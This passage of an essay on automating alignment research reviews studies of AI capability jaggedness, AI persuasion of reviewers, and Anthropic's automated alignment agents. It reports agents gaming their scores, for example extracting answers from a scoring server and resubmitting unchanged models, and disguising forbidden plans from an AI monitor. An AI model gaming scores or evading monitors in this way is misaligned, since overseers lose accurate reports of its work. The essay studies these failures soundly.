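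The general factor does help with forecasting. If all the skills move together, developers can estimate from a model's overall score how far it is from matching experts at its weakest skill. But this only works if the skills keep moving together, and Epoch AI gives two reasons why they might have done so until now. In a "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated but rise together because developers work on each one to meet customer demand. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and advanced maths didn't improve along with it. In that world, a research skill that few customers ask for could fall behind without the overall score showing it.

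### If progress is fast

Another reply is that if AI improves quickly enough, only months might separate the first ability at which it matches humans from the last. A planner could then treat all the matches as one event.

If every skill in the illustration improved ten times as fast, and the AI was again three standard deviations below experts at judging safety when it matched them at code, the three years between the first and last match would shrink to less than four months. But the AI would still be three standard deviations ahead of experts at code by the time it matched them at judging safety, because both skills would have improved at the same rate.

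So the reply works for someone who only wants to forecast the year in which AI overtakes people at everything. It gives much less reassurance about a bootstrapping plan, which has to get safety research done between the time AI matches people at the first task and the time it matches them at the last. If that takes three years, people can find out where the AI is reliable and reorganise their work around it, but if it takes four months, they may still be checking its code when it is ready, or appears ready, to take over their jobs.

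How much warning they get also depends on whether abilities arrive in surges. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) announced a large study of this question. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) contrast two patterns in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a set of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it gradually improves at almost everything.

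Forty-one language models were tested on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work task from a US government catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the work rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept it without edits. Across all the models, 60% of answers scored 7 or higher, and 27% were better than an average worker's.

The results look like a tide, in that newer models improved on short and long tasks by about the same amount. Models were only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to give an acceptable answer on tasks that take people ten times as long. The best models went from 60% success on tasks of an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, models took 2.7 months to reach the same success rate on tasks twice as long, or about nine months for tasks ten times as long. Mertens and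 colleagues caution that such doubling times can exaggerate progress when success depends so little on task length.

This is good news for the latest-date argument in one respect, because if office work is a guide, a lagging skill should improve visibly for years before it reaches expert level. But research may not be like office work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured how success falls with length on research and software tasks, and its curve is about four times as steep as the one for office work. Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference and think the most likely is that METR's tasks have more definite answers. If so, a long software project could go from out of reach to routine fairly suddenly, while messier work improved more gradually.

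The MIT tasks also left out much of what researchers do. Each task had to fit into a single prompt with all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. They didn't have to open files, run anything or discover halfway through that they were answering the wrong question. Even so, success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in the text-based parts of installation and repair, so AI can improve at every kind of work and still be much better at some than others.

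### Why the skills are uneven

AI capabilities are jagged largely because developers can train a model best where they can check whether it succeeded. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works well for crisp tasks, such as code and maths problems with known answers, but no program can mark a fuzzy task such as choosing a research problem.

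Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may make models more jagged, and that more or different text in the first stage of training may make them less so, but they didn't test either idea. The amount of text also matters. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scored GPT-5 at 57% of human-level general intelligence, found that models are strongest in areas with vast training data, such as general knowledge, writing and maths, but have serious gaps elsewhere, notably in learning from experience after training.

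If checkability is the main cause, AI should match experts at the crisp research tasks first and at the fuzzy ones last. That order is awkward because people need the skills used in the fuzzy tasks to interpret the results of the crisp ones.

### Would automated AI research close the gap?

Morris and colleagues allow that jaggedness may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced AI could teach itself whatever it was still bad at. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that this is much harder than it sounds, because AI gets good at what it can practise and has nothing to practise on for most tasks. The internet is full of advice about running companies, but it contains few step-by-step records of the work itself and how it turned out. Coding is the main exception, because the text available to learn from is the work itself.

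Reed argues that neither a better learning algorithm nor simulations would solve this. However efficiently a model learns, it can't learn from data that don't exist, and automated researchers confined to a data centre couldn't tell whether their simulated customers or voters behaved like real ones. They would improve whatever they could score and mistake the score for the skill. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed's example is a coding benchmark on which the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that passed automatic grading.

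Automating AI research could increase jaggedness, not just leave it in place as Reed claims. In the illustration, suppose AI starts speeding up its own development in January 2030, when it matches experts at code, and that this doubles the rate of progress in writing code and running experiments but doesn't affect the other three skills. The AI still reaches expert level at judging safety in January 2033, but by then it is six standard deviations ahead of experts at code instead of three. With the cap at 3, the jaggedness index rises only from 1.14 to 1.24. Without the cap, it would be 2.54.

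The weakest part of Reed's case is the assumption that skills learnt in one area carry over poorly to others. Reed admits that reinforcement learning may generalise better than AI companies have shown, and in Epoch AI's deep world it would. AI companies are also less short of data on research than on restaurants or elections, because they employ researchers and could record which projects those people chose, what they tried next and how it turned out. A model could use these records to practise choosing problems.

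Reed expects AI to learn most skills eventually by working in the real world, where customers and competitors provide the missing feedback. Judging safety is harder to practise, because most of the practice would have to come from stand-ins, such as the deliberately misaligned models that OpenAI planned to train.

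## Persuasion: a skill in which AI passed human experts early

Persuasion looks like a fuzzy task, since there is no single correct argument for a tax policy and good debaters disagree about what makes a speech work. Yet by early 2026 AI had overtaken human experts at persuasion, at least in written conversation, while Leike was still reporting little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in research.

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments compared AI models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people, over 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated the proposal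 again. Conversations typically took 14 minutes. The table shows the shift in opinion beyond that of a control group, which chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best crowd workers from a tournament of 1,154 | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
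| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters were a strong expert baseline. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average effect then rose by one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

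In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Talking to a canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

### What "superhuman at persuasion" covers

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well.

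The AI could say far more in a quarter of an hour than any human, but it was about as persuasive as a well-prepared expert when both said the same amount. It was therefore far past the debaters if "human-level" is judged by output, and level with them if it is judged at equal length.

The result also covers only text conversations between strangers, in which one side was paid to take part. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

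AI has been much less persuasive outside such conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

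The covert chatbot may have been weak because it had to wait for the user to mention the policy, rather than because it was secret. The open conversation was only about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that when one American campaign used AI chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections, only 1.7% of them replied. Tadepalli calls persuasion one of the few fuzzy tasks where researchers can compare test results with real life, and takes the disappointing results in real life as a warning about other fuzzy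 tasks, including AI research. An AI that does well in a well-defined test of research judgement might do much worse in a laboratory.

### Reviewers have to pay attention

Limited attention protects voters, who can delete a campaign text without reading it. People who review an AI's research plan for safety work don't have this protection, because their job is to read long, fact-filled documents. They are in much the same position as the people Hackenburg and colleagues paid to take part.

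Those people were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the other person thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate, according to the London School of Economics summary *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025).

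Expert reviewers should resist persuasion better than the general public, but it is hard to say by how much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Neither group consisted of specialists with time to check the sources.

*Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories. A version that supplied facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade worked about as well as the original, while one that had to persuade without evidence did much worse. These results are reassuring because they suggest that AI persuasion depends on giving people reasons, which is also what a good research report does.

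But the reasons an AI gives don't have to be true to persuade people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. When allowed to lie, the chatbots could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies. It would be worth giving the same instruction to an AI that does alignment research, although it wouldn't prevent honest mistakes, and a scheming model might ignore it.

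As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI submits 100 studies, of which 25 are sound, and reviewers approve 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the rest. They approve about 37 studies, and 40% of those are unsound. If the AI gets better at presenting its work and reviewers start approving 40% of the unsound studies, they approve about 52, and 57% of those are unsound. The laboratory then relies mostly on unsound studies, even though the quality of the AI's research hasn't changed.

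If the AI is just as persuasive as in the second case but its research improves so that half the studies are sound, the unsound share of approved work drops to 31%. What matters for the plan is therefore how far the AI's ability to convince reviewers exceeds its ability to be right. Training an AI on reviewers' approval could widen that gap, since it rewards convincing work whether or not it is correct.

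### Research ideas that looked better than they worked

The closest thing to a direct test is *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). In an earlier study, experts had judged research ideas from an AI system to be more novel than ideas from human researchers. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. All the ideas were for new ways of instructing language models. The researchers were randomly assigned their ideas and could not change the central method. Each spent about a hundred hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

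These are the average scores, out of 10, before and after the work:

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every criterion but ended up behind. Their scores fell significantly more, though the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance in an analysis that counts each idea once.

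This is partly because the first reviewers had to assume the methods would work. One wrote that, if the experiments succeeded, an AI idea would make "a solid paper worthy of acceptance at any conference". The AI also proposed studies that were impressive but impractical. Reviewers were enthusiastic about one plan to recruit native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, but the researcher who carried it out had to replace the speakers with an AI judge, and a later reviewer marked the project down for it. Six AI ideas had their human evaluation replaced in this way, though leaving them out didn't change the overall result.

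This supports the worry only in part. It shows that experts can overrate AI proposals much more than human ones, but not that an AI persuaded anyone, because nobody argued with the reviewers and the proposals may have appealed to them by accident. The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and only six of the projects were about safety.

Newer results are mixed. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), blind reviewers scored AI proposals only 4 points below human papers from 2026 on presentation, but 20 points below on expected success. The AI proposals still looked better than they were, but this time the reviewers noticed before anyone ran an experiment. The human papers were also a harder standard than Si and colleagues' human ideas, since people usually finish and publish papers only on ideas that more or less worked.

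Having another AI review the ideas may not help. *HindSight* (2026) checked whether AI-generated ideas resembled papers that researchers published later. Ideas that an AI judge rated as more novel were less likely to have a match, though an idea without a match could still be good and might be ahead of its time.

A more promising answer is to run the experiments automatically. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), GPT-5 tried to implement several models' ideas for two machine-learning problems, and got between 42% and 78% of them to run. On both problems, the best of 50 ideas from the model Qwen3-235B beat the standard solution. Ideas were selected by score, so it didn't matter how well the other 49 read.

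But that only works when there is a score. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, points out that finding out whether a seemingly novel idea really is novel takes expensive experiments, which nobody can do at the proposal stage. In conceptual alignment research, there may be no later stage at which to do them. Someone judging an argument that a superintelligence would stay honest is in the same position as Si and colleagues' first reviewers, but without later results to correct a mistake.

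### Do the dangerous skills come first?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in October 2023 that AI would be superhuman at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He was right about text conversations. That summer, Leike had left open which skills would come first.

Persuasion's early arrival doesn't show that dangerous skills generally arrive before useful ones. Coding is a very useful skill, and Claude was already writing almost all of Leike's colleagues' research code during the persuasion experiments. Research judgement, which people need to resist a persuasive but mistaken AI, lagged behind.

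Persuasion probably came early because an AI could do it with abilities it already had. Language models could recall facts and write quickly long before they were good at research, and in a short conversation that was enough to beat people with years of practice. Persuasion is also easy to measure. A researcher can ask people what they think before and after a conversation, though it is much harder to find out whether they were right to change their minds. A developer can then train a model on the change in their answers. Simon reports that in a study of more than 42,000 people and 19 models, this kind of training increased persuasiveness more than making a model bigger did.

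Ben Millwood, who made the point about chess programs and intuition, thinks the usual question of when AI will be "better than humans at everything" is the wrong one. In Millwood's view, that milestone is a proxy for several thresholds that matter more: when AI can greatly speed up research, when it could take power from people, when it develops goals of its own, when it transforms the economy, and when it deserves moral consideration. These could come at quite different times, and the milestone becomes a worse guide to them as AI approaches it.

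AI might greatly speed up research while people still do part of the work, for example by helping them automate the rest. An AI might become able to threaten people once it can carry out cyberattacks by itself or has a lasting memory, even if it still reasons worse than they do in some ways. Millwood concludes that an AI's weakness at some task is reassuring only if the danger depends on that task. An AI that is bad at judging safety could still persuade a reviewer that a system is safe, and its bad judgement would make its persuasiveness more dangerous.

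The obvious reply is that developers don't need to know the order in advance. They can measure the useful and the dangerous skills separately, as Leike proposed, and compare them before giving a model more responsibility. Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that this is possible for persuasion, and their results suggest limiting how much an AI may write to the person reviewing its work. Millwood's thresholds would then be a list of things to test for.

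I think this reply is right in principle, but the measurements are harder to use than it suggests. The same skill can look huge or negligible depending on the test, as the 21 points and the 1 point in Velez and colleagues' experiment show. A developer would therefore have to test persuasion on reviewers doing real reviews. It could, for example, plant known errors in research reports and count how many of those reports the reviewers approve after discussing them with the AI.

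The useful skills also take far longer to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues could see the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation in about 15 minutes. Si and colleagues needed about a hundred hours of expert work to test a single research idea, and after testing 43 ideas they still couldn't say whether the AI's or the humans' were better.

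## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: experiments with a score to improve

When an AI can run the experiment and a program can mark the result, research ideas are much easier to test than they were in Si and colleagues' study. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which Claude agents worked on alignment problems that could be tested this way. The agents proposed methods, tried them out and worked to raise a score.

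### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April study dealt with weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with guidance only from a weaker one. The problem goes back to OpenAI's Superalignment team. Nobody can yet try out supervising a superintelligence, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a small model and the superintelligence with a larger one:

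1. Train a small model, the teacher, on questions with correct answers, and record its score on new questions.
2. Have the teacher answer a further set of questions, mistakes and all. Train a large model, the student, on those answers and record its score.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, the best the student could do with perfect supervision.

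A student that merely imitated its teacher would learn the mistakes too. But a strong model may already know how to do the task, and then even a poor teacher can point it in the right direction. The "performance gap recovered", or PGR, measures how well this works:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

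Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on the answers of a model about as good as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Results were particularly poor on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is a concern because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

The analogy with superintelligence is also imperfect. A future model's training data will include a lot about how people think, so it may copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's mistakes. GPT-4 had also learnt from text by people who could already do the tasks, whereas a superintelligence would have no examples of superhuman work to learn from.

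### Nine agents and a scoring server

Leike worked on the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The study used two small Qwen models, a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

To set a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code. They could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and get back the PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data, and otherwise left it alone.

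The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. One of their methods, which scored 0.75, trained the student only on the half of the teacher's labels that best fitted how the student itself grouped similar examples. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", but they could follow it, and understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with those solutions would have.

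Without the vague directions, the agents all settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A fixed workflow of planning, coding and testing made them perform worse, because they could no longer quickly check an idea before committing to it.

The comparison of 0.97 with 0.23 favours the agents. They worked for 800 hours, or a hundred eight-hour days, which is about seven times as much as two people working every day for a week. The agents also started with the people's code and could invent new methods, while the people only tuned methods that others had published. The experiment therefore shows how much $18,000 worth of agents can add to fourteen days of human work, but not what two researchers would have found with the same freedom and a hundred days.

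### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem:

- On a set of maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which made both teacher and student unnecessary.
- Some agents trained the same model from many random starting points, kept whichever scored best and used it to train the next one.
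- Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server. They changed a single prediction, resubmitted the whole set and watched whether the score went up.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but unlimited scoring also inflates the results of entries that don't cheat, because an agent that checks every variation against the same test will end up with a method that suits that test.

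The agents' results on other tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The researchers applied the two methods that had done best on chat to maths and coding, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still about double the human baseline for coding. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made performance on coding worse.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic sold to customers, using the company's own training systems. The score improved by half a point, which could be chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* put this failure in its headline. Both that article and Anthropic's own post describe the method as the agents' best, but according to the technical report, it was one that had scored 0.78, and the researchers tried only one simple way of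 getting the model to state its preferences. The trial therefore gives little evidence about the 0.97 method. It does support Wen and colleagues' broader warning that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

### Ten alignment failures

The August study moved from a stand-in for a future problem to faults in existing chatbots. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, they picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that showed it clearly and three to five benchmarks that measured it.

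A run began with four agents that searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. Read the survey and the leaderboard of earlier attempts, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method, before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to an AI monitor, which rejected methods that used benchmark data or that copied answers from Claude or any larger model.
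4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and post the result for the other agents.

On each benchmark, a method was scored by the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which a weak result on any benchmark lowers more than it would lower an ordinary average. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%, and one that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

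The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for "reward hacking", or exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). On deception, the small model would correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, then go along with a document that named Sydney. The winning method trained the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The training also included documents with true statements, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything.

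A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions, but this check was loose. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All ten still passed because the test was too small to distinguish such drops from chance. If those losses are real, a company would hesitate to use the fixes in a product.

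### One proposal against 150 attempts

The most prominent comparison between the agents and people in Anthropic's summary of the study is on deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and six experienced researchers closed 20%. This compares the agents' best work with the people's typical work, because the 85% is the average of the best results from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six people's proposals.

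Comparing best with best is fairer. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten faults:

| Fault | Human ideas | Best human idea | Best agent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 51% | 82% |
| Jailbreaks (tricking a model into harmful help) | 7 | 10% | 67% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% |
| Prompt injection (obeying hidden instructions) | 3 | 2% | 79% |
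| Power seeking | 1 | 0% | 41% |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% |

The agents still outscore the humans every time, though some of the human scores would be higher without the capability check. One human idea for deception closed 68% of the gap but failed the check. The only human idea for power seeking closed 23% and also failed.

The agents lead partly because they made more attempts. Each agent figure is the best of roughly 150 methods (44 for reward hacking), while each human figure is the best of at most seven. If people and agents had equally good ideas and the scores were normally distributed, the best of six would be about 1.3 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 150 about 2.6.

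Feedback probably explains more. The researchers had up to eight hours to describe a method in a web form, and Anthropic then carried it out. They couldn't see the results and fix what had gone wrong, although that is most of what empirical researchers do. Scoring by geometric mean especially disadvantages people who can't make such fixes, since a promising idea scores zero if it neglects one benchmark. The agents, by contrast, could see what had failed and try again half an hour later.

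These people had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults, but researchers at leading laboratories might have done better. Chen and colleagues rightly say that they don't regard the result as a direct comparison. People could iterate only in April, when they stuck to published methods. In August they could propose anything. A fair test would give experienced researchers the same problem, chips and leaderboard for several weeks.

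The agents' cost advantage is harder to explain away. They overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents working that long at about $4 an hour each cost about $128, not counting the chips, while a researcher at $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours. Giving people more attempts would improve their ideas but also widen the difference in cost.

### Human-written starting ideas

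Chen and colleagues found that agents did about equally well with or without a person's idea to start from. They started a fresh run from each of the 30 human ideas, telling the agents to carry it out faithfully first and then improve on it or replace it. They compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. If people had better ideas but less time to test them, the runs that started from human ideas should have done better.

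They also tried giving five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks. These agents explored a wider range of methods at first, but within about 20 attempts they had converged as much as the others, and teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead. This was surprising because different starting directions had helped a great deal in April. The literature survey may explain the change, since the April agents had only a few existing methods to start from, while the August agents could read summaries of dozens of papers before their first attempt.

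The survey also limits what the finding shows. The agents without a human-written idea still had many published human ideas to use, and relied on them heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a technique from a 2023 paper. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method had the same core, taken from earlier work. So the experiment suggests that one more proposal from an experienced researcher adds little once the agents have read the literature. We can't infer from it how they would do on problems with hardly any literature, which may include many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence.

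### Whether the fixes carried over

For each fault, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The chosen methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original.

A further test used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and then rates the model's worst response from 1 (safe) to 10. The agents' methods improved the ratings for almost every fault, but by very different amounts. In one set of audits, the winning method for prompt injection lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to a perfect score. The winning method for deception lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way, although it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did just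 as well in the audit. Later gains on the leaderboard may therefore have improved benchmark scores without making the model more honest, but too few methods were audited to be sure.

The choice of benchmarks strongly affected whether improvements carried over to other benchmarks. When one team worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

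### A Claude model trains its successor

In most of these experiments, a strong model fixed a much weaker one, whereas a bootstrapping plan needs weaker models to fix stronger ones. But in one trial, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method, and it had to reduce all ten faults at once without making the model refuse harmless requests or become more aware of being tested.

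After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

This is the closest either study comes to one generation of AI aligning the next, and it went much better than the April trial on Sonnet 4. That trial took a method from a tiny model and applied it to a large one, while Sonnet 5 could search on the large model directly. But the result has several limits. Sonnet 5 worked towards the same audit that supplied its final score, and Anthropic's normal training has to deal with many problems besides these ten. The two models were also almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index, so the trial is weak evidence about larger steps. Sonnet 5 also started with an early Opus 4.8 that had already had some alignment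 training.

### The work that people still did

People chose the ten faults and decided what would count as fixing them. For every benchmark they considered, they read about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand. They also had to anticipate how a model could look safer without being safer. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got 48 out of 100 for safety, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable submission got 22. If nobody had thought to check for refusals, the agents' best result would have been a much less helpful model.

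In August the agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could not extract answers one at a time as the April agents had done. The check for cheating was partly automated. AI monitors read the full transcripts after each run and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score. In ten it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the cheats became a reported result.

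The true rate of cheating could be higher, since the 2.4% figure includes only what the monitors caught, and Opus 4.8 made the final decision about transcripts from other copies of itself. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down plans to cheat in its reasoning, which later models may not do.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without gaming them. For problems like these ten, the evidence supports this conclusion, and it fits Leike's hope that many cheap attempts can make up for poor research taste. But designing an evaluation is a fuzzy task, the kind that worries Bowkis and colleagues most. A retitled version of the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized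 Alignment Failures*, drops the word "reliably" and limits its claim to faults that researchers already know how to measure.

Some faults will be new, or so rare that nobody has a benchmark for them, so the agents will have no score to improve. Others may take too long to observe. In 48 hours, one chip can train and test nearly a hundred methods if each takes half an hour, but only one if the fault appears after two days of work. Chen and colleagues accept that alignment could progress more slowly than capabilities for this reason.

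Better weak-to-strong methods might help with the fuzzy tasks. Anthropic suggests using them to train agents to judge work that people can't easily grade, such as a plan for a research project. Carlsmith similarly wants to automate empirical alignment research first and use it to help with the rest. In these two studies, though, the agents improved scores that people had designed, and nobody tested whether the agents could design a good score themselves.

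### Human-level by which reading?

The agents do best when "human-level" is judged by output. On these problems they produced more working methods per dollar than people did, and the results took little work to check because a program did most of it. The deception audit is a reason to discount their lead somewhat, since a method that closes 82% of the gap on benchmarks may have solved much less of the real problem.

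The average reading doesn't settle whether the agents are roughly human-level, because the studies don't score each research task separately. They combine reading the literature, writing code and running experiments into one score, and they don't score choosing a problem or judging whether a system is safe. Any average would depend on guesses for the missing scores, and those guesses could put the agents above or below human level.

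On this evidence, the automated researchers don't meet the every-task reading of "roughly human-level", because people did the fuzzier tasks themselves. Anthropic likewise calls the April study "certainly not a sign" that its models are general-purpose alignment scientists.

A laboratory could probably let agents tune a training method against a good set of benchmarks and be no worse off, provided that someone checked the winning method for side effects, but it couldn't replace the people who chose the benchmarks. In April those people failed to foresee any of the ways the agents would game the score, so even people weren't doing this part of the work at the level the plan needs.

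## Choosing problems and designing experiments: two tests of research taste

In both of Anthropic's studies, people chose the problem and agents did the experiments. Many researchers expect choosing problems to remain a human job the longest, because it depends on research taste, which they think will be the last research skill AI acquires. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how much of the company's own research Claude now does, describes taste and judgement as a human advantage "for now".

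Claims like this are hard to check without a date. In March 2026, David Africa gave several dates in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* to help a team decide which alignment research to do itself and which to fund.

| Kind of work | Example | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a known test on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6–12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Week-long tasks feasible by mid-2027, but not a whole research cycle |
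| Formalisation | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to write a test for it | A modest gain, perhaps twofold, from using AI as a sparring partner, and no big change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding what the field should work on | Probably last |

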